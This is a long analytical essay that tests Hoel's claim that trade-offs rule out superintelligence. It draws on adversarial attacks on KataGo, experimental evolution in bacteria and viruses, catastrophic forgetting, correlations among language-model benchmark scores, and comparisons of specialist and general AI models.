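In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat their main target, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would reply, but could not look inside it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version that used the network without searching,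 and 973 of 1,000 against one that used 4,096 visits per move.

The attacker plays Go poorly. It gets KataGo to surround some of the attacker's stones with a ring of KataGo's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People can understand and use this "cyclic" attack, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

This is a real counterpart of the sequences that defeat a predictor by running its program, but this weakness is avoidable. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player's moves would be good whatever the opponent was planning. A perfect player could therefore publish its program without risk, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player with a fixed rule.

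KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training games. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network that didn't search, and none of 400 against one that did. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023 that searched with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. The first was the developer's method, which had by then been applied for longer. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how often the new attackers won.

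| Defence | Visits per move for the defender | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Same network, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same network, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

For the third defence, the team used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network, in case that type caused the vulnerability. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks.

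The attacks took much less computation than the defences. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training the defender, and the one that won 42% used 26%. Searching more helped the defenders, though not enough to make them safe. Most of the new attackers used another version of the ring, but the one that won 91% of its games used a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo apparently played as if it could capture one stone back, which the rule against repeating an earlier position didn't allow.

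Whether this weakness matters depends on the opponents. KataGo with 4,096 visits beats the original attacker 2.7% of the time. Suppose it always beats everyone else. It then wins 99% of its games if one opponent in a hundred uses the attack, but only 51% if half of them do. Opponents who can choose when to attack will make the second case more likely, so KataGo's average win rate against past opponents can be badly misleading.

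The results support Hoel to some extent. KataGo is superhuman by any ordinary standard, yet it loses to a strategy that a novice can learn to beat. But a trade-off between abilities doesn't seem to be the reason. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because playing well on average and resisting attacks don't fundamentally conflict in that game. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, the same kind of training that AlphaGo Zero used. A program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges. If they are right, a better training method could remove the weakness, although nobody in these experiments found one.

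We also can't easily tell how people would do under the same conditions. One of the attackers needed computation equivalent to 500 days on a single graphics processor before it won 60% of its games at 256 visits. Nobody can test a human player's replies to that many positions, so we don't know how many blind spots of this kind people have. People do seem better at learning from the ones they discover. Human players find the different versions of the ring much alike and about equally easy to handle. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat nearly every version it had practised against, but it still lost to new ones.

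## Trade-offs in organisms

Hoel's first premise is that no organism could be fitter than every living species in every environment. Biologists agree, and they imagined a similar creature decades before he did. His explanation, that a gain in one environment brings losses in others, is more controversial.

### The Darwinian demon

Life-history theory studies how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and reproduction. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* describes a "Darwinian demon", an impossible organism that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* credits the name to the biologist Richard Law. If nothing prevented it, natural selection would keep raising every component of fitness until Darwinian demons replaced other organisms.

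One obstacle is energy. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, the theory assumes that an animal has a finite supply, so energy spent on maintaining the body can't go to growth or reproduction. Suppose a bird collects 100 units and spends 60 on its own body and 40 on eggs. It can lay more eggs only by spending less on its body, and birds with very large broods struggle to survive until the next breeding season. But a bird that collects 150 units could spend 90 on its body and 60 on eggs, and do better than the first bird at both. Limited energy therefore rules out the demon, but one animal can still be better than another at everything.

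A body also has only one shape at a time. The long, narrow wings that let an albatross glide for hours over the sea would hinder it in a dense forest.

Finally, one gene can affect several traits. *Evolutionary Perspective in Child Growth* reports that animals engineered to produce too much growth hormone die younger, and that a deficiency prolongs life. Biologists call it "antagonistic pleiotropy" when a mutation improves one trait and worsens another, or helps in one environment and harms in another. The second kind is the closest thing in biology to Hoel's principle.

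The demon is perfect in a single environment, whereas Hoel's superorganism has to win in all of them. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* states as a fact that no organism outcompetes all others in all environments, and suggests that this is because mutations have different effects in different environments. But those effects don't have to be opposite. A mutation could speed up growth by 10% in one environment and 2% in another, without doing harm in either. We need experiments to find out how often mutations that help in one environment are harmful in another.

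### Bacteria raised on one sugar

The longest-running experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* with glucose as almost their only usable food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles six or seven times. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter on glucose than their ancestor.

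If adapting to glucose is a handicap elsewhere, the bacteria should have become worse at using other foods. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) tested this by measuring growth directly. An earlier study had seemed to show such a decline using a dye that measures respiration, but Leiby and Marx found that the dye test also showed a decline on glucose, where the bacteria had obviously improved. At 20,000 generations, their growth measurements showed 165 cases in which a strain grew faster than the ancestor on a given food and 99 in which it grew more slowly. By 50,000 generations, there were 119 gains and 167 losses.

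The losses may reflect a true trade-off, in which mutations that helped on glucose did harm elsewhere. Or unrelated mutations may have damaged genes that the bacteria no longer used. Some of the populations had become "mutators", with faulty DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If the second explanation is right, the mutators should have lost the most.

| Strains | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor | Share slower |
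|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 | 75% |

Bacterial strains with a high mutation rate, called mutators, lost more metabolic abilities than strains with a normal rate, which still had more gains than losses after 50,000 generations. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators recovered 35 of the 61 abilities they had lost completely. The other strains recovered 6 of 23.

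The experiment probably understates how often adaptation to glucose did no harm, because Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the earlier study had reported losses. But some of the gains may not be side effects of adapting to glucose. For example, the most consistent improvement by 20,000 generations was on acetate, which the bacteria excrete, so they may have adapted to eating it. The experiment also found some true trade-offs, such as every population's early loss of the ability to use the sugar ribose. Leiby and Marx say that only engineering the mutations one at a time could show what caused each loss.

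Leiby and Marx compared the chemical reactions each food requires and found no tendency for losses to be worse on foods that bacteria process very differently from glucose. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* gives the general principle that tasks interfere less the more similar they are, which would lead us to expect such a pattern.

Decay from disuse is a poor model for Hoel's principle. Bacteria that occasionally needed the other foods would keep the ability to use them, because natural selection would remove the damaged genes. An unused computer program doesn't decay, although a neural network can lose old skills while it learns new ones.

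### Parasites and viruses with several hosts

Some experiments find a clear disadvantage to being a generalist. Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, bred a parasite in four genetically uniform lines of mosquito. The specialists lived in only one line, while the generalists lived in a mixture of all four or in each line in turn. After 13 generations, the specialists were best at infecting their own line and worst at infecting the others. The generalists' ability to infect was intermediate on every line.

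The results are more mixed for phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. In *Host range evolution of the bacteriophage Φ 6*, Ferris and Burch collected a random sample of mutants that could infect a new host. Most of the mutations made the virus grow worse on its original host, but the others had no inherent drawback. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) reports that a few such mutations improved growth on the original host. Later mutations can also cancel the harm from an earlier one.

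Bono and colleagues think the main disadvantage of generalists is that they adapt more slowly. Suppose a species divides its reproduction equally between four habitats, and a mutation gives a 4% advantage in one of them and has no effect in the others. The average advantage is only 1%, so the mutation spreads about a quarter as fast as it would in a specialist confined to that habitat. In an arms race between a parasite and its hosts, a specialist could therefore stay ahead even if no mutation that helps on one host does harm on another. In experiments with phi-6, specialists adapted faster than generalists on the original host.

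This is probably the best biological support for Hoel's view that specialists outcompete generalists. But it depends on how natural selection spreads mutations through a population. An engineer, by contrast, can install an improvement for one task right away, even if the task rarely comes up.

### Specialists without a trade-off

*Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master* (Remold, 2012) reviews evidence that generalists can do as well as specialists in environments they share, which makes it puzzling that there are so many specialists. Remold argues that mutations with fixed effects can't explain why both exist. If mutations always helped in one environment and hurt in another, generalists couldn't match specialists. If they helped everywhere, just by different amounts, specialists wouldn't last. Remold's solution is that a mutation's effect can depend on which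 other mutations the organism already has, which geneticists call epistasis.

For example, a virus might have two possible mutations, P and Q, with these effects on its growth:

| Mutations | Growth on host 1 | Growth on host 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P only | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Q only | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| P and Q | 1.2 | 0.9 |

A population that lives only on host 1 benefits equally from either mutation. If Q arises first, the virus becomes a specialist, and P no longer gives it any advantage on host 1. A virus with only P would grow just as well on host 1 and better on host 2. The specialist exists because of the order in which the mutations arose, even though a virus that dominates it was possible. So we can't infer from the number of specialists in nature that generalists have to be worse.

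Nobody can yet predict these effects reliably. *Interactions between epistasis and pleiotropy in generic models of complex traits* (Brooks, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a large set of yeast mutations in many genetic backgrounds and several environments. Only some of the mutations followed the patterns that the paper's theory describes.

### "Often, perhaps always"

Hoel is right that helpful mutations "often" do harm in other environments. Most of the phi-6 mutations in Ferris and Burch's sample did, and so did some of the changes in Lenski's bacteria. The studies measure different things, so there is no single figure for the harm, but it ranges from none to a complete inability to grow.

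The evidence does not show that trade-offs always occur. *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes them as "far from universally observed", and *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach* says that studies have often failed to detect them. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* compares two related plant species, a generalist and a specialist. In both, the genotypes that did well in one set of light and crowding conditions tended to do well in others.

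Hoel could reply that the trade-offs exist but researchers have looked in the wrong places. Laboratory organisms usually have plenty of food, which can hide a disadvantage that would matter in the wild. In *Bacteriophage specificity is impacted by interactions between bacteria*, a generalist virus reproduced as well as a specialist on the prey they shared, but it broke down faster when it had to wait for that prey to grow. The plants may also have had trade-offs that the study couldn't detect. As with the two birds, some genotypes may collect more energy than others and so do better at everything.

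This reply becomes less interesting the further we have to look for a drawback. If every conceivable environment counts, we can invent one in which any change is harmful, just as the buddy environments penalize any agent that differs from another. It would then be true that mutations always have a drawback, but that wouldn't tell us whether an organism can improve in all the environments it is likely to meet.

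### Better in many environments at once

Biology strongly supports the claim that no organism is best in every environment. But an organism can improve in many environments at once, as many of Lenski's bacteria did on glucose and several other foods.

*The problem of mediocre generalists* describes a yeast study that shows how trade-offs can coexist with improvements like these. Specialists performed best at each metabolic function, and a boundary called a Pareto front marked the combinations that no generalist could exceed. An organism on the front can get better at one function only by getting worse at another. But many genotypes were below the front, where an organism can improve at several functions at once. If intelligence has a similar front, Hoel's argument needs evidence that humans are near it.

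Invasive species show that a native species can be far from the best possible competitor in its own habitat. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels, the local specialists, in most of England and Wales. But grey squirrels carry a virus that kills red ones, and many invaders do well partly because they have left their own parasites behind, so their success isn't simply a matter of better design. Invaders also fail in many other places.

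Generalists as a group don't seem to do worse than specialists either. *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* surveyed microbial communities and found that generalists persist better than specialists and give rise to new species faster. Hoel expects his principle to apply more when the environment changes a lot, but *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations of Drosophila* reports a three-year experiment in which changing conditions favoured generalist fruit flies. By contrast, *The evolutionary improbability of generalism in nature* (2011) argues that many apparent generalists are really several specialized species that look alike.

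Compared with other primates, humans have shorter gaps between births and also live long after they stop reproducing, according to *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*. In exchange, we have a long, helpless childhood and mature late, so we are not Darwinian demons. But we have spread to almost every habitat on land without evolving a new body for each one, because we can make clothes, boats and fires. This seems to me the biggest problem with using organisms as a model for intelligence, since intelligence let one species get around many of the trade-offs that bodies impose.

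### The "organic lunches" reply

The blogger Kaura similarly argues in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that individual humans are nothing like a superorganism, but human civilization is a reasonable approximation of one. Tardigrades may survive disasters that would kill us, but we can remove them from a square kilometre if we want to, and they can't do the same to us.

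Most of the post is about why human intelligence stopped where it did. Kaura lists several constraints on the brain:

- Thinking uses a lot of energy and produces heat that the body has to get rid of.
- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.
- Smaller, denser neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already close to the size at which they start firing at random.
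- Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, and long connections between distant brain areas are expensive.
- Chemical noise forces the brain to do much of its work redundantly.

None of these trade-offs follows from a law about intelligence. A computer doesn't have to be born, and it can have a separate cooling system and power supply. Evolution also selected our ancestors for having children, which often depended more on being liked than on being right. Kaura accepts that a machine will eventually face trade-offs, but thinks it can first give up the many things our brains do that only an animal needs.

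Kaura also disputes Hoel's picture of mental abilities as sliders that mostly work against each other. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and some savants have exceptional skills without notable loss elsewhere. When two styles of thinking conflict, a machine might switch between them more easily than people can.

The correlation between abilities is real, but it doesn't refute Hoel. Healthier or better-nourished brains could be better at everything and still have to divide their resources, like the bird with 150 units of energy. The savants are better evidence against him, because even one person with an extraordinary ability and no loss elsewhere counts against the claim that a gain in one ability always brings a loss in another. But we would have to test that person very thoroughly to be sure there was no loss.

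Hoel's fallback argument was that specialists would outcompete any generalist. Kaura answers that people will build a generalist anyway, because somebody has to make sense of what the specialists produce, and that it would eventually use the specialists better than we can. This is plausible but speculative. One commenter accepts that machines could surpass us, but suggests that if a mind has to be a complicated collection of specialized parts, progress will be gradual and many different AIs will share the world. So trade-offs could affect how superintelligence arrives even if they don't prevent it.

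### Limits on any physical system

A machine without the constraints on brains would still be limited by energy, time, memory and data. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that computers use so much more energy than brains that superintelligence is out of reach, especially since it would have to surpass a large population, not just one person. A brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine needed a thousand times as much power for the same thinking, it could match one brain with 20 kilowatts, which is easy to supply. Matching a million brains would take 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. But their argument concerns present-day semiconductors, so it shows at most a practical barrier that better chips or algorithms could lower.

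Kaura may underestimate how efficient brains are. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that biological cells are already close to the maximum possible energy efficiency. If so, machines may never use much less energy than brains for the same amount of thinking. They could still think more, because a machine can be supplied with far more power than a person gets from food.

Time is a weaker constraint on machines than on brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light crosses a 300-metre building in a microsecond, 1/1,500 of that time. A machine can still become so large that signal delays between its parts slow it down. Memory is also finite, but engineers can add more of it to a machine because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

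Some limits apply no matter how good the hardware is. Another commenter on Kaura's post points out that some problems require a proven minimum amount of computation. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, even for a superintelligence. Noisy data also sets a limit, because halving the typical error in an average takes four times as many independent measurements, however intelligent the system is.

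*Limits to Learning* argues that data is the fundamental limit on intelligence, whatever it runs on, and that humans surpassed other primates largely by accumulating knowledge over generations. A machine could read all of that knowledge and choose its next experiments better than we do. It would still have to wait for the results, and Kaura agrees that the physical world is slow. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear and can't be predicted from existing knowledge, a superintelligence would also need ten years to discover them.

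## Trade-offs in AI systems

Hoel applies his principle to software, arguing that adapting a neural network to one task makes it worse at others and that specialists will outcompete any generalist. His data come from a talk by Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University who studies programs that play video games.

### Twenty-three programs and 49 games

According to Hoel's summary of the talk, no program did well across all the games, even though the games weren't very different. Togelius's team had tested 23 programs, called controllers, on 49 simple arcade-style games (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2016, *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*). Most of the controllers tried out moves in a simulator and chose the one that seemed to lead to the best result. Each controller played all five levels of each game five times, so it played 1,225 times in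 all.

The best controller won 637 of its plays (52%), while one that moved at random won 122. When the team sorted the games into groups, each group's leading controller had the best record in at most about 60% of that group's games. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses the same games and controllers, also says that no algorithm dominates all the others. Bontrager and colleagues mention an earlier finding that changes to a standard search method can help in one game and hurt in another, which supports Hoel more directly.

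But many of the failures weren't caused by trade-offs. The largest group of games was hard for every controller, and it included four that no controller ever won. If a trade-off had been the only obstacle, some specialist should have been good at these games and bad at others. Bontrager and colleagues think most of the hard games have too many possibilities to search. In another game, Camel Race, the player only has to hold down the right-hand key for a long time. People find this easy, but it is difficult for a program that looks only a limited number of moves ahead.

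The study also includes a partial counterexample to Hoel's claim about specialists. The team built a program that checks whether the player has a "use" button and whether the player can die. If both are true, it runs one controller, and otherwise it runs another. This program won 695 plays, more than any single controller. The result shows that a very simple rule for choosing between specialists can help, though the team chose the rule using the same games, so it might do less well on new ones.

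An earlier study that Togelius co-wrote shows how much the choice of environments matters. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015) asked whether a computer could tell good games from bad ones from how programs played them. They compared 18 games designed by people with 65 generated at random by a computer. The table shows how often four of their seven controllers won.

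| Controller | Designed games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer, built for arcade-style games | 45% | 26% |
| Standard search | 25% | 28% |
| Random moves | 6% | 21% |
| Does nothing | 6% | 18% |

The more sophisticated controllers were far ahead in the designed games, but in the random games they did only slightly better than a program that never moved, much as the no free lunch theorems would suggest. In the random games, Explorer won less often than standard search, although it had the highest average score. Its assumptions about arcade games helped it a lot in the designed games and may have hurt it slightly where they were false.

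The 2016 results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, although it trained a separate network for each game. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, often well below expert level. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a test made up of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 62.7% on it in September 2026.

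### Forgetting

A problem called catastrophic forgetting gives some support to Hoel's claim that training handicaps a network. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2. While it learned the second set of sums, it lost nearly everything it had learned about the first.

A small example shows how this happens. A toy network has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and outputs ax + by for inputs x and y. It has to learn two tasks, called Go and poker. For Go, it should output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. For poker, it should output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Each round of training changes a and b just enough to get the current task right.

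| Latest training | a | b | Go output (should be 1) | Poker output (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poker | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go again | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poker again | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Learning poker undoes half of what the network had learned about Go. The damage halves each time training switches between the games, and the values of a and b approach 1 and −1, which solve both tasks exactly. The network forgot Go because the poker training didn't measure how well it still played Go, not because the two tasks conflicted.

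If the network has only the number a, its output is the same for both tasks, so no training can make it output 1 for Go and 0 for poker. This is a trade-off of the kind Hoel describes, and adding b removes it.

Large models can also lose old abilities when they are trained on new tasks. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation and questions about a passage. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training greatly reduced these declines. This takes extra computation, and it isn't an option for a system that has to keep learning after its old data are gone. But engineers can keep a copy of the old network and return to it when needed, which evolution can't do with an organism.

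### Interference and narrow programs

Training on all the tasks at once prevents this kind of forgetting, but the tasks can still interfere with each other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for space in the network or push its adjustable numbers in opposite directions. It also says that tasks with a similar structure can help each other. So whether adding a task does harm depends on the other tasks and on how much room the network has.

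Step-by-step reasoning can also help on some kinds of questions and hurt on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave language models several tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern. When the patterns were in text and the model had eight answers to choose from, turning off step-by-step reasoning improved the results of the four models that allowed it. The effect was mixed when the models had to write their own answers or the patterns were pictures. This trade-off is between two settings of the same model, so a model could avoid it by learning when to use each.

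Narrow programs still beat general ones at some tasks, such as chess. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models on the website Kaggle. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, roughly that of a casual club player. Specialized engines like Stockfish have ratings above 3500. Newer language models may well play better, but a model that reasons in words would struggle to compete with a program that examines millions of positions per second. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods did because its designers built and trained it specifically for that task.

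Chess engines show that specializing works, but not that a general model would have to give up much to play chess well. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team trained a network with 270 million parameters to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. GPT-3, which is small by today's standards, has about 650 times as many. If strong chess needs so few parameters, lack of capacity is probably not the main reason language models play badly. Their developers have had little reason to train them on hundreds of millions of chess positions when a free engine plays better.

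### One factor behind most test scores

Language models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. If getting better at one task usually made a model worse at others, scores would often move in opposite directions. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, so we could predict most of the differences in scores from one number for each model's general ability.

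Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar figure, 79%, for 96 versions of recent models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a figure of 65.6% from an earlier study. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half of the variation. The studies use different tests and methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in each study one dimension is much more important than any other.

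This doesn't rule out trade-offs. In the example below, each model has a training budget that its developer divides between coding and maths.

| Model | Budget | Coding score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| D | 40 | 18 | 22 |

A strong common factor is compatible with a perfect trade-off between coding and maths. With a fixed budget, each extra point in coding means one point less in maths. But budgets vary much more than how developers spend them, so the correlation between the two scores is 0.91 and a single factor accounts for about 96% of the variation.

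The example still counts against Hoel's conclusion. Models C and D each dominate both A and B. A machine can surpass people without being better than every other machine with the same budget, so a trade-off between C and D wouldn't prevent either from being far better than people.

Zhu tested how much of the common factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Release dates explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. After he adjusted the scores for release date, the factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation common to the tests, down from 74.5%. So some models are better than others of about the same age on most tests, although they may have had larger budgets. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

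Some of the remaining variation is systematic. When Zhu tried to predict each model's score on one test from its scores on the others, the best methods were slightly more accurate with three factors than with one. Epoch AI found a weak second dimension that separates models good at using computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and advanced maths. It called this "Claudiness" because the five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The pattern may reflect Anthropic's priorities rather than a necessary trade-off.

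Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Neither world contains the handicap Hoel describes, but the contingent one would make a superintelligence more expensive, especially in fields where training data is scarce or nobody is paying for progress.

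All these studies also leave out the best specialists. Stockfish isn't in the data because it can't answer a question about biology, and Epoch AI says that highly specialized models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. The common factor is therefore evidence that a better general model tends to be better at most things, but it is not evidence of how general models compare with specialists.

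### A specialized programmer and its successor

OpenAI compared the two directly in 2025, using three of its own models. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason step by step. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 adapted to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, was o1's successor.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how it specialized o1:

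1. It gave the model more training on difficult programming problems.
2. It had the model write 10,000 solutions for each part of each olympiad problem.
3. It ran the solutions on test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped together those that gave the same outputs.
4. It ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier olympiads and submitted up to 50 solutions per problem, the same limit that human contestants have.

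OpenAI's report gives ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and scores from the olympiad, where a gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points.

| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The general model, o3, beat the specialist by a wide margin without the hand-made strategy. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those of its faster solution.

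This is evidence against Hoel's claim that specialists will outcompete generalists, but the comparison was uneven because the specialist, o1-ioi, was based on the older o1 and o3 had much more training. Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points, so a specialized version of o3 might have beaten o3. OpenAI didn't report whether o1-ioi had become worse at anything else, so the results don't test whether specialization is a handicap, but they show that a specialist's lead can be temporary when general models improve quickly. o3 was also much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, so it hadn't improved at contests by giving up other kinds of programming.

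Developers still find it worthwhile to build specialized systems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a general programming model that scored 304 points in an olympiad test, and 502 after five rounds of revising its solutions. The team then used what it had learned to build another system specifically for the 2026 olympiad.

### Neither of two leading models dominates

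The best general models also have different strengths. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up. The Humanity's Last Exam scores are from OpenAI's own table. That test is a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, which the models answered using tools.

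| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |

Neither model dominates the other. Which one has the higher average depends on the weights, as it did for the generalist and the specialist, but here the result isn't very sensitive to them. Astra has the higher average unless ARC-AGI-3 gets less than about 16% of the weight.

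The scores don't show that Astra did worse on the exam because it was better at the games. The two companies use different data and training methods, and either could have put more work into one kind of problem. The comparison also reflects only one point in time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

### Calling a chess engine

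A general model that plays chess badly can run Stockfish and copy its moves. Hoel would probably object that he meant one brain or one neural network that does everything. But the model and the engine together choose actions in response to what they observe, so they count as one agent, and the moves work equally well against an opponent wherever they came from.

There is no clear line between a collection of specialists and a single mind. Some large language models send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network, selected during processing. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that breadth requires specialization inside the model. They also describe the brain as "a system of systems". If specialized parts disqualified a machine from being a single agent, they would disqualify people too.

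Comparing a language model that can use a chess engine with a person who can't is unfair. A person who copies Stockfish's moves plays about as well as a model that does the same, so the engine doesn't make the model superhuman compared with people who have the same tools. The model has an advantage only if it chooses or uses its tools better than they do, or can run many more of them at once.

One drawback of choosing a tool is that the agent sometimes picks the wrong one. Suppose a generalist scores 0.85 at every task, while each of ten specialists scores 0.95 at its own task and 0.2 at the others. A dispatcher looks at each task and picks a specialist.

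| Dispatcher picks the right specialist | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.95 |
| 95% of the time | 0.91 |
| 87% of the time | 0.85 |
| 75% of the time | 0.76 |

The specialists are worth using only if the dispatcher chooses correctly more than about 87% of the time. Falling back on the generalist when the choice is uncertain can improve the results. Recognizing a chess problem is easy, so dispatching mistakes should be rare for most of Hoel's examples. When nothing identifies the task in advance, the system has to find the right specialist by trial and error. The regret bounds can limit the resulting losses if mistakes aren't permanent.

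Calling a specialized engine also takes time. In a chess game with one minute per player, a 40-move game leaves 1.5 seconds per move. A model that takes two seconds to call the engine for each move will run out of time, however good the moves are. It could avoid most of the delay by handing the whole game over to the engine at the start. That wouldn't work if the model also had to talk to its opponent and use what it learned to choose its moves, because the engine doesn't take the conversation as input. Such information is more relevant in poker than in chess, since a player's remarks may reveal something about their cards.

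A composite system can perform nearly as well as the best specialist when tasks are easy to recognize and don't depend much on each other. It has more trouble with tasks that need several skills at once. Planning world domination, which is on Hoel's list, is probably one of these tasks.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Hoel that specialists have an advantage, but they reach a very different conclusion. They want AI researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the term has no agreed meaning and people aren't general either. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

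The argument against general systems begins with the no free lunch theorem. On this argument, no general-purpose method works best for every problem, so a definition that covers every computable task isn't feasible. But the theorem applies to specialized systems too, and it doesn't establish whether one broad system or many narrow ones will do better on the problems that matter.

They then put the argument in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero. If 100 units are divided equally, ten tasks get 10 units each, while a thousand tasks get 0.1 each. This argument is closer to what Hoel needs than the no free lunch theorem, which ignores the resources that computation uses.

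The argument still depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system divides its energy equally among tasks. With 100 units, it could instead spend 50 on the most important task, 25 on the next, 12.5 on the one after that, and so on forever. Every task would get some energy and the important ones would get plenty, although no division could give more than 100 tasks a full unit each. The second assumption is that each task needs its own energy. There are infinitely many sums, but a child who learns the method for adding doesn't have to learn them one by one. The more that tasks have in common, the less a generalist loses by taking on another.

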